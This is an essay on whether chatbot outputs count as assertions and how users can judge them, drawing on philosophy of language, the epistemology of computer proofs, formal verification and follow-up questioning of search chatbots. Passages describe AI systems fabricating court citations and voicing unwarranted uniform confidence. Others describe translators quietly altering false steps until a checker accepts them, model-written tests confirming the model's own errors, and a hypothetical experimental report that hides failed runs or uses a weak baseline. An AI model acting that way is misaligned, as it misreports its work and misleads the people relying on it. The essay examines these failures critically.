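A parent asks a toddler what he did today, and he says "zoo!" The parent learns where he went, but it is unclear whether the toddler has asserted anything. He may only half understand the word, he has a weak grasp of what other people think, and losing credibility does him no real harm. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they put chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of abilities. A chatbot commands far more concepts than a toddler and conforms better to the norms of assertion, but they don't claim that it is closer to full assertion overall.

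Williams and Bayne support their view with experiments on the internal states of models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, or true statements as false. Williams and Bayne take such states to be somewhat like beliefs. Eric Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital, and these play part of the role of an intention. Tests of whether models can reason about other people's minds gave brittle results at the time. The experiments on internal states make it implausible that a model contains nothing at all like a belief, but they don't establish that a model draws on such a state when it composes a citation.

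Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, since a person either has promised or hasn't. Williams and Bayne answer that children must somehow get from babbling to asserting, and that a gradual change is more plausible than a sudden one. This is a good account of how the ability develops, but it is less helpful to a user who has been given a citation and wants to know whether anyone is bound to defend it. Adults avoid this problem with toddlers by not relying on them for anything important.

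### Make-believe and meaninglessness

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning but that people can sensibly treat them as if they did. His main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had made her delusional. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a fiction, like a theatregoer who weeps at a character's death, and wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

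People can learn from this kind of pretence. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone by looking for the arch of the foot. Mallory thinks that pocket calculators work similarly. There is no intention behind the marks on the screen, but the user takes them as an answer to her question, and she learns the sum because they reliably match the results of arithmetic. Whether she can learn from a chatbot likewise depends on its training data and design. When a chatbot invents a citation, its output fails to match the facts.

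Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats a chatbot as just a more convincing prop than a calculator, although its inner workings are closer to a human speaker's than a calculator's are. Describing Schwartz as playing a game is also odd, because he relied on ChatGPT in a real lawsuit. However, Mallory could reply that an accountant using a calculator is playing a game too, and he accepts that some users are mistaken about what they are dealing with.

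In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the first half of Mallory's view. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and assume that she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and that only the speaker's attitudes, which may be quite inarticulate,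 connect it to one of them.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that belonging to a linguistic community is enough for a speaker's words to refer. Suppose Lucy knows the name of the mathematician Peano only from a web page that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. On their view, the same is true of a model, which also gets its names from such people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

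So the argument depends on the second premise. They support it by pointing out that models learn to predict tokens, many of which aren't meaningful units, and that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. The point about vectors holds only for the first step of the computation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later steps combine each token's vector with information from the surrounding text, so "bat" after "cricket" and "bat" after "vampire" end up with different vectors. This removes one reason for thinking that models can't have intentions, though it doesn't prove that they do.

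Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people learn from chatbots. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence, a passer-by would read it as though a competent speaker had written it, and they call the meaning she supplies "ersatz meaning". On their view, ChatGPT's description of *Varghese* said nothing and so was not false, and the first false claim was the one Schwartz read into it.

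In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili traces much of the dispute to different ideas of what asserting requires. He argues that outputs meet these requirements to different degrees, so models assert in one sense and not in another. For example, the *Varghese* output presented a decision as real, but it is doubtful that anyone was therefore bound to defend the claim. Marsili allows several kinds of assertion, whereas proto-assertion is a single ability that models partly have. His view explains the conflicting intuitions well, but it doesn't tell users which kind of assertion to care about. For someone about to rely on a citation, the kind that makes somebody answerable for the claim seems the most important.

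### Bullshit and the polite liar

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to language models. They argue that a model's purpose is to produce convincing text, so its true and false statements come from the same indifference to truth. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has misperceived something. They also separate soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. The charge of soft bullshit is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether models have intentions.

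The term "bullshitter" fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well when developers reward correct answers, because truth then affects which behaviour the training strengthens. Even if such a model pursues the reward and not the truth, its answers can be worth having, like those of a student who learns dates only to pass a good exam. The term is harder still to apply to a model that has learned to abstain when it lacks support, since a lack of support gives a bullshitter no reason to stop talking. How far training helps depends on the subject, because training on mathematics problems with known answers may not make a model more accurate about the names of court decisions.

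*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) also starts from Frankfurt but faults the tone of the answers. Human raters tend to prefer complete and polished replies to hesitant ones, so training on their ratings teaches models to sound equally sure of everything. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that the model had no real-time access, the model apologised and agreed.

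A model can be good at judging its own accuracy and still fail to express doubt. Suppose it assigns 70% confidence to each of fifty answers and gets thirty-five right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if every reply begins "The answer is", the reader can't see the doubt. People use "probably" and "I think" to take on less responsibility for a claim, and a uniform tone removes that signal. Training a model to be correct doesn't restore the signal, and training it to abstain when its confidence is low does so only partly, because it may still state all its remaining answers in the same tone.

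DeVilling proposes to compare how firmly an output states a claim with how well the evidence supports it:

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

A value near 1 means the two match, and an invented citation stated without hedging would score far above 1. DeVilling concedes that measuring the denominator is an unsolved problem. One possible measure, overlap with retrieved documents, depends on which documents are in the collection.

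The diagnosis of tone is more persuasive than DeVilling's stronger claim that the ratings contain no signal about truth. Raters can notice some errors, and DeVilling cites work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, although users found them less helpful. Developers can therefore reduce the fault if they accept that users may find the models less helpful. The transcripts illustrate the behaviour but do not show how common it is.

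### Who answers for the invented decision

Suppose the user who asked for a court decision isn't a lawyer and hasn't shown the citation to anyone, but turned down a settlement because of it. She then learns that the decision doesn't exist.

If the citation was a proxy assertion, the company behind the chatbot made it and must defend or withdraw it. A legal publisher that sells the chatbot as a research tool is a better candidate for the asserter than the developer of the underlying model, because the publisher has vouched for the chatbot's answers about law. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the chatbot asserted nothing, so nobody has broken a norm of assertion unless a person or company was speaking through it. The user can still complain about the product, as she could about a faulty thermometer. Much the same follows from Mallory's view and from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, except that on these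 views the user also supplied the meaning herself.

Löhr would let her hold the chatbot responsible in some broadened sense, but its apology would not bring back the settlement. Williams and Bayne don't assign responsibility, but their comparison with toddlers suggests that she may correct the chatbot while the adults in charge of it deal with the consequences. Under Marsili's pluralism, the answer depends on which kind of assertion is at issue. The critics who speak of bullshit and polite lying hold the developers responsible, since they chose what the training would reward.

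The positions agree much more about a lawyer who puts a chatbot's citation in a brief. Whatever courts decide about whose statement the chatbot's output was, the lawyer has made her own statement and must defend or withdraw it. On MacFarlane's account, she could pass a judge's challenge on to another asserter whose word she had relied on. She cannot do this if the chatbot asserted nothing and nobody asserted anything through it.

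## Judging outputs as computations: instruments, tests and checked proofs

Even if nobody asserted the court citation, the user can judge it as something a machine computed. In the 1970s, after a computer carried out part of a mathematical proof, philosophers began to argue about what people can learn from computed results.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any of them, a calculation no mathematician could repeat by hand.

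Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changes what "proof" means. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it through and see that each step follows. But belief in the four-colour theorem rests partly on evidence that a program and a machine worked properly, much like belief in the result of a physics experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form and is more respectable only because people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

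Paul Teller replied that being surveyable helps people recognise a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and therefore on assumptions about whoever or whatever performs them. Neither reply removes Tymoczko's demand for evidence of reliability. ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz about *Varghese* was, like "Simon says", an appeal to authority without such evidence.

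Tyler Burge went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), arguing that a person can learn a theorem from a computer's proof without first collecting evidence about the computer. He extended the default trust in speakers to machines, because intelligible text normally comes from a rational source and a computer can inherit rationality from its designers. This is plausible for the four-colour program, whose programmers chose its instructions to test those arrangements. It is less plausible for ChatGPT, because nobody programmed it with instructions for finding court decisions, and its made-up text about *Varghese* was also intelligible.

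### Opaque but reliable

Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque to her if a being like her could never know all of that. Language models are essentially opaque to people because producing each token takes billions of arithmetic steps. They would remain so even if companies published their training data and all of their models' parameters.

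Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept such opacity in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Under their computational reliabilism, a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true results and doesn't do so by luck. Nobody has to follow the simulation's steps, but someone does need grounds for calling it reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four. For a simulation of air flowing over a wing, engineers can first verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against a wind tunnel. Second, they can test its robustness by checking whether the result holds when the assumptions vary. Third, they can look at how earlier simulations of this type turned out. Fourth, they can ask experts, who know what the equations leave out.

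A language model does poorly on most of these. There is little to verify beyond the software that runs the model, because the right answer to a legal question isn't the solution to an equation. Developers can validate a model by comparing its answers with known ones, but the result holds only for questions like those they used. Robustness is a known weakness, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme showed by repeating legal questions. A track record goes out of date when the company replaces the model under the same name. Experts can explain in general how training works, but not why it led to this page number.

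The conditions are easier to meet for a narrow product. A legal publisher could freeze one version of a model, restrict it to requests for citations, test it on a few thousand such requests and repeat the test after every change. A user whose request resembled those in the test would then have the kind of justification that Durán and Formanek describe.

### The comparison with a thermometer

A thermometer measures one quantity, and its liquid expands almost evenly, so its maker can calibrate the whole scale by marking the liquid's level in melting ice and in boiling water and checking a few points in between. Heersmink and colleagues stress that a chatbot, by contrast, is multifunctional, since the same program translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions about history. A tester also can't fill in the gaps between questions, because a model can do well on one topic and badly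 on a closely related one, as Magnus found with inductive risk.

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose nine in ten requests to a model are common legal questions, which it answers correctly 99% of the time, and the rest are for obscure citations, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%, far higher than the 60% that matters to a lawyer who wants an obscure citation.

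Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. One can describe the process behind a belief broadly or narrowly, and each description has its own success rate. For example, one could describe the process that produced the *Varghese* citation as ChatGPT answering questions, naming court decisions without a search tool, or naming decisions about the Montreal Convention. There is no agreed rule for choosing among these descriptions. Mallory declines to offer a single theory of how far to trust chatbots, arguing that different designs deserve different levels of belief. A sensible user would want the narrowest description for which somebody has run enough tests, but often no description has been tested enough.

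### Proofs that a small program checks

The reliability of the source doesn't matter when the output is a formal proof that a proof assistant can check. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A model could write 999 bad proofs for every good one, and the bad ones would only waste computing time. Statistical detectors, by contrast, only estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

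Georges Gonthier completed a proof of this kind for the four-colour theorem in 2005, using Rocq, then called Coq. Believing the theorem still requires trusting a computer program, but that program is now a general-purpose kernel that people can read and that mathematicians use for many other proofs.

Language models have made far larger proofs practical. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom Math staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations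 and report that the kernel checked every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude had already written 13 million lines in 11 days to prove that theorem.

The work on the classification exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were small, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove a different way. Experts had believed a true theorem for decades partly because of arguments that didn't quite work as written.

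Nobody will read 43.1 million lines, and Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised this kind of objection to proofs about computer programs in the late 1970s. They argued that people come to believe theorems because mathematicians read, teach and reuse the proofs, and that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about software. Gavran (2026) explains in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* why engineers are now interested in such proofs anyway. AI agents write programs that people no longer understand in detail, so people need some other assurance that the programs are correct, and the same agents reduce the work of writing proofs.

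The mathematician Benjamin Friedman shares Tymoczko's worry about authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he won't know that OpenAI's recent results are true until he has studied them himself. He has a point if knowing a theorem means understanding why it holds. But this is a strict general condition on knowledge, because hardly any of the people who rely on the classification of finite simple groups have worked through all 15,000 pages of its proof. Anyone can also run Lean's kernel on their own computer, whereas the Martians in Tymoczko's thought experiment had only Simon's word.

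### Whether the formal statement is the right one

People have to check that the formal statement is the one its author meant, because the kernel can't. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since anyone with a little algebra can understand the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It's harder for the classification of finite simple groups, because its statement depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in one of these definitions would turn it into a different theorem.

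*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how a slip can go unnoticed. Researchers gave Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). Kimina's translation treated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

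The example comes from Cornish and colleagues' *FaithformBench* (2026), a collection of 12,784 reasoning steps with altered counterparts. The benchmark tests a translator by altering a valid step and checking the translation with a proof assistant. If the translation of a false step is provable, the translator must have changed the meaning. All four specially trained translators that the team tested often corrected wrong input without reporting it, and general-purpose models did so significantly less.

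Experts found a similar pattern in *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the software removed the error by revising its translation until Lean accepted it. The translations are therefore less reliable for incorrect steps, where the student most needs the check.

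Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. According to a passage from this post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so a reader who took the mere presence of Lean code as a guarantee would be responsible for the mistake.

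The written proof and the formal proof can also differ in their reasoning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to its written proof. A correctly stated theorem with a checked proof is true even if the written proof differs, but the mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps. Bastounis and colleagues also show that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

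### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. He and his colleagues posted a fix an hour after another programmer reported the bug.

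The false proof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently, because that copy had an unrelated bug, which the developers had already fixed in a newer version. A cautious reader can run current versions of both checkers, since a false proof would have to exploit a different bug in each to pass both.

### Proofs about software

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A fuzz test can show only that a program didn't crash on the inputs tried, whereas these proofs cover every input under 64 MB. According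 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that no such input to those entry points causes a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their length in its title, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion lines.

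The guarantee covers single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor that runs Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't exclude other bugs, and a library that never crashes may still compute the wrong answer. Keles sees an advantage in proving things about the compiled program, because nobody then has to trust the compiler. People still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. He wants engineers to name the properties they have proved instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

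An attack on a compression library called lean-zip showed both the value and the limits of such proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes the attack. AI agents had written the library and proved that decompressing its compressed data returns the original. The blogger removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know about them, then had it attack the code with over 105 million fuzzing runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs in code that nobody had proved anything about: a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

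A verifier can also accept a program that comes with almost no statement of what it should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, a language in which programmers can state what a program's result must satisfy. On one standard set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no such statement, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification of the task. The prompt, copied from earlier work, didn't ask for these statements, so the figures are better evidence of how little "verified" can mean than of how well the model can write specifications.

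The team also built a system that required a link to a specification, but 11.48% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 14.82% on another. One possible cause is a specification that is too weak. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification.

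### Tests that the same model wrote

Most code comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failed test is useful evidence because anyone can repeat it and see the wrong result. It is harder to say how much evidence a passed test gives that the program is correct.

The programmer who writes blog.ploeh.dk argued in January 2026 that tests work best when people have seen them fail. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test before the feature exists and runs it, expecting it to fail. If it passes, it can't be testing the feature. Someone who asks a model to write tests for finished code skips this experiment, so the tests may pass because the code is right or because they compare a value with itself.

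There is a further problem when one model writes both the code and the tests. Suppose a program has to calculate a 30-day filing deadline, and the model's code wrongly counts the first day. If its tests contain the same assumption, they will confirm the wrong date. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that 80% of such programs are right and that right ones always pass. If independent tests catch 90% of the wrong programs, a program that passes is right with probability

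$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 98\%$$

If the tests share the code's assumptions and catch only 20% of the wrong programs, the probability that a program that passes is correct is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 83%, only slightly higher than the 80% before testing.

One remedy on blog.ploeh.dk is to sabotage the code, check that the tests fail, and then undo the change. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did. It wouldn't expose the wrong deadline, because a test that expects the wrong date also fails when someone breaks the code. To catch that error, a person has to work out the date from the court's rules. The blog's other suggestion, that people write the tests and models write the code, deals with both problems, although its author doubts that many programmers will do it.

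### Experimental reports and historical claims

A report of an experiment is harder to check than a program. A reader may be able to recompute the figures from the logs, but must also judge whether the comparison was fair and whether the conclusion follows. For example, a model might test a new training method and produce a report that it works almost as well as the best human-designed method. The model may have compared its method with a badly tuned version of the human-designed one, or left out the runs that went wrong.

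Such a write-up could overstate the result even if every measurement in it were correct. To find this out, a reader would need the logs or would have to repeat the work, which might take similar resources. A reader therefore can't treat a model's account of its experiment like an instrument reading.

Checking a claim about the past usually ends with somebody's testimony, because nobody can rerun a historical event. In March 2023, Heersmink or a colleague asked ChatGPT for the date of the *Mona Lisa* and got 1802, while Google's search engine gave the correct answer, 1503. Anyone can check the date in an encyclopedia in a minute, but only because historians studied old documents, many of which are people's reports.

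Claims that something never happened are even harder to verify. A lawyer can confirm that a decision exists by opening it, but to confirm that no court has decided a point, she has to rely on the database being complete and her search being good enough. If a chatbot tells her why judges ruled as they did and their opinion gives no reason, she may have no source to check.

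## The case for judging the exchange instead of the single answer

A lawyer who checks a chatbot's citation against a law report is testing a single output, but she can also ask the chatbot another question. Mike Caulfield, who teaches students to check claims they find online, thinks people misjudge chatbots when they treat the first reply as the result. He judges them by what a user has learned after one or two well-chosen follow-ups.

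### Conversation as a series of proposals

In the early 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation as building a common ground, the set of propositions that the parties take for granted. Caulfield explains the model in *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information* with an invented example. A woman tells a man that Heloise has just walked into a café called Vivace, and so proposes that they both treat this as true. He may accept it and ask what Heloise is doing there, or reject it because Vivace isn't open yet. His objection is also a proposal, and she rejects part of it because the café opens at 6:30 on weekdays. He may also ask how she knows, and learn that their friend Lucia has texted from the café. Even if Lucia mistook someone else for Heloise, he now knows when Vivace opens and that Lucia goes there.

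Caulfield applies the model to Google's AI Mode, a form of search that answers in prose and takes follow-up questions. He had given it a shop's current advertisement for an LG Blu-ray player. The reply was partly useful but stated that the advertisement was clearly old, which he knew was false. When he asked why, the next reply supported the false claim with facts that were new to him: the player dated from 2017, LG had discontinued all its Blu-ray models in 2024, and older ones might not support Dolby Vision, a picture format he wanted. He rejected the main claim but kept the smaller ones, and says the exchange saved him from a substantial mistake.

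Caulfield concedes that these facts may not be why AI Mode misdated the advertisement. That hardly matters here, because he wanted to know about the player, not why the chatbot got the date wrong. The bigger problem is that AI Mode had just been wrong when it supplied the facts. It searches the web, which gives some reason to believe the facts, but LG's own specifications would give a better one.

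Common ground also works differently with a chatbot. Claims the user has rejected stay in the model's input and can still influence its next output. A user can also accept a claim without noticing, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT for cases without questioning its argument about bankruptcy. In an interview on Teaching in Higher Ed's *Deep Background*, Caulfield explains that he avoids the word "conversation" because it makes the software sound too human. His use of Stalnaker is most convincing as advice to users to treat each statement as a proposal they can refuse.

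### Asking for evidence on both sides

Caulfield (2025) writes that many errors in chatbots with search are "the result of an investigation aborted too soon". Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photograph supposedly of Shirley Slade, an American pilot of the Second World War. AI Mode usually handled this common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally repeated it, because it had accurately summarised web pages that were wrong. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against the photograph being real. The reply began by calling the evidence on both sides compelling but ended by firmly rejecting the photograph.

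Caulfield deliberately keeps his follow-up prompts neutral. kau.sh's *sorting prompt* quotes him as saying that a second pass "without putting a thumb on the scale" almost always gives a better result. He says in the interview that arguing doesn't help, because the chatbot either changes its answer, leaving the user to wonder whether she pressured it into agreeing, or sticks to it. "Are you sure?" has a milder form of the same problem, since it hints at an error without saying where to look. Caulfield judged it a bad follow-up after what he calls "a very minimal test", though a 200-question benchmark described in Digital Journal found that the effect of such challenges varied by model.

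*What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* also explains why Caulfield asks twice. He had seen a post that blamed Bowlero, a company that owns bowling alleys, for the decline of bowling leagues. He pasted it into AI Mode, ignored the reply, and asked for the evidence for and against the claim that Bowlero is bad for league play. When he asked the same question without the post, the answer seemed better suited to someone deciding whether to go bowling that night. With the post in the context, the answer set league players' complaints against the company's finances. According to that answer, one busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings in about $50,000 over 36 weeks.

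The second answer was more balanced, but it also contained a new claim that needed checking. Many of its citations led to Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it. He had learned what the two sides argue, as he intended, but not yet whether the company's supporters have their numbers right.

Caulfield reports that in more than a thousand tests, nearly any neutral follow-up improved the answer. He built the automatic grader himself and doesn't say how large the improvement was, so others can't easily assess the finding. He attributes the improvement to the extra time and accumulated context that a second prompt gives the system. If he is right, a chatbot that searched for longer before its first reply would need fewer follow-ups.

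"Aborted too soon" also doesn't describe every error. ChatGPT couldn't open a law report when it produced *Varghese*, so there was no investigation for Schwartz to continue. And a user who leaves with a false belief about a photograph has still received a wrong answer, even if one more question would have corrected it.

### Finishing outside the chatbot

Since 2017 Caulfield has taught SIFT, which stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* proposes a version for people who check claims with AI. His project list, *Mike Caulfield /projects/*, dates the rebuild to March 2026. The user first puts the claim into the chatbot without worrying about the wording. She then asks about the evidence and requests better sources, such as more recent or more academic ones. Finally, following Caulfield's slogan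 "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM," she clicks the links and verifies that the chatbot has presented the sources accurately.

The original method often began with whoever had published the claim. Caulfield moved that step later because social media platforms now demote links, many good sites charge for access, and short videos rarely name their sources. The person who shares a claim is usually only passing it on. He compares questioning that person to asking a mail carrier who delivers a flyer about oil profits about his background in economics.

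Caulfield's *SIFT for AI*, which describes an earlier version, includes a class exercise that shows why the last step matters. Students examined a claim that chocolate improves memory. AI Mode linked to a news page about the research, and from there they found the journal article. Its highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. The students then asked AI Mode for a table that matched the evidence for the claim with rebuttals, and discussed which evidence they found convincing.

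Caulfield calls the 2026 version a draft and says he lacks the resources to test it. He discloses that it builds partly on work Google funded in 2025. The best SIFT courses he has seen took about seven hours and included a lot of practice, so an experiment that showed people the four steps for a few minutes wouldn't be a fair test.

### When another turn adds support

Caulfield's advice doesn't explain why one follow-up should be worth more than another. Brett Reynolds offers an answer in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, published in August 2026. He assesses the whole arrangement of model, prompts, records, tools and people active for a particular task. He counts its output as answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the output and the facts can change what the arrangement produces or what people accept.

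The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing, and may be true, whether it comes from a calibrated laboratory test or from a model that generates it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The laboratory's statement is strongly answerable because logs and reference standards can expose a mistake, while the model's is only weakly answerable.

A model can inherit some answerability from its training. If historians corrected a date long ago and later writers repeated the right one, a model trained on their work will probably give the right date. But a court decision issued after training can't affect the output unless something brings it into the exchange. Reynolds therefore uses the term "corrective control" only for arrangements that can detect and repair new errors through live routes sufficiently independent of whatever produced them.

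He lists five conditions, all necessary for correction. Suppose a chatbot produces a doubtful citation. Information about the real decision has to reach the arrangement, for instance by searching the law reports (target access). Something has to detect the mismatch between the citation and the decision (detectability), and the check must not just reproduce the original error (independence). The mismatch also has to be specific enough to show what needs fixing (attribution), and it has to lead to a better answer in time (uptake). In *Mata*, the warning from the airline's lawyers was independent and specific, but uptake was missing because the passenger's lawyers didn't withdraw the citations.

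Another turn adds support for an answer when it gives the model new information. A search can bring in records, and a failed test can show the model what to revise when it runs its code. A document that the user pastes in gives the model text to work from when answering questions about it. While Reynolds was preparing his paper, a coding agent reported that some sources were unavailable, and he directed it to a local library of references.

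Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information from the law reports. Asking a model without tools for evidence on both sides is somewhat better, because it may generate considerations that the first answer omitted, but it can't recover a fact that training didn't preserve. Developers can also sample several answers and choose the most common one. This can remove occasional arithmetic slips, but it won't expose a citation that the model invents every time. Reynolds says the method strengthens agreement within the model without adding an outside check.

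Searching can also fail. The index may be out of date, or the system may retrieve half of a record or a passage that resembles the answer only in its wording. Reynolds calls this decorative retrieval, because the user sees the signs of research without its benefit. In the tests that *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes, failed retrieval was the most common cause of error, at 38.8%. In another 32.7% of errors, the model found a relevant source whose details didn't correctly answer the question.

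Reynolds would measure a checker's independence by counting how often it repeats the model's error when the model is wrong, and how often it objects to correct answers. Both figures are needed because a checker that rejected everything would never repeat an error. A second chatbot trained on the same web pages could often repeat the model's errors.

A correction also may not outlast the conversation. If a user supplies a counterexample and the chatbot revises its answer, the next conversation still begins with the same model and can contain the same error unless the product stores the correction. One successful exchange is therefore weak evidence about whether the next user will get a correct answer.

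Reynolds has not yet tested the theory on real systems. He proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions, one answerable from guidelines and the other requiring a measurement of a particular patient. His theory predicts that access to records will help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If records helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. He admits that a simpler theory, based only on the relevant information each tool supplies, predicts the same result. His five conditions are useful for diagnosing a failed check even if the simpler theory predicts performance just as well.

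### Outputs as unfinished claims

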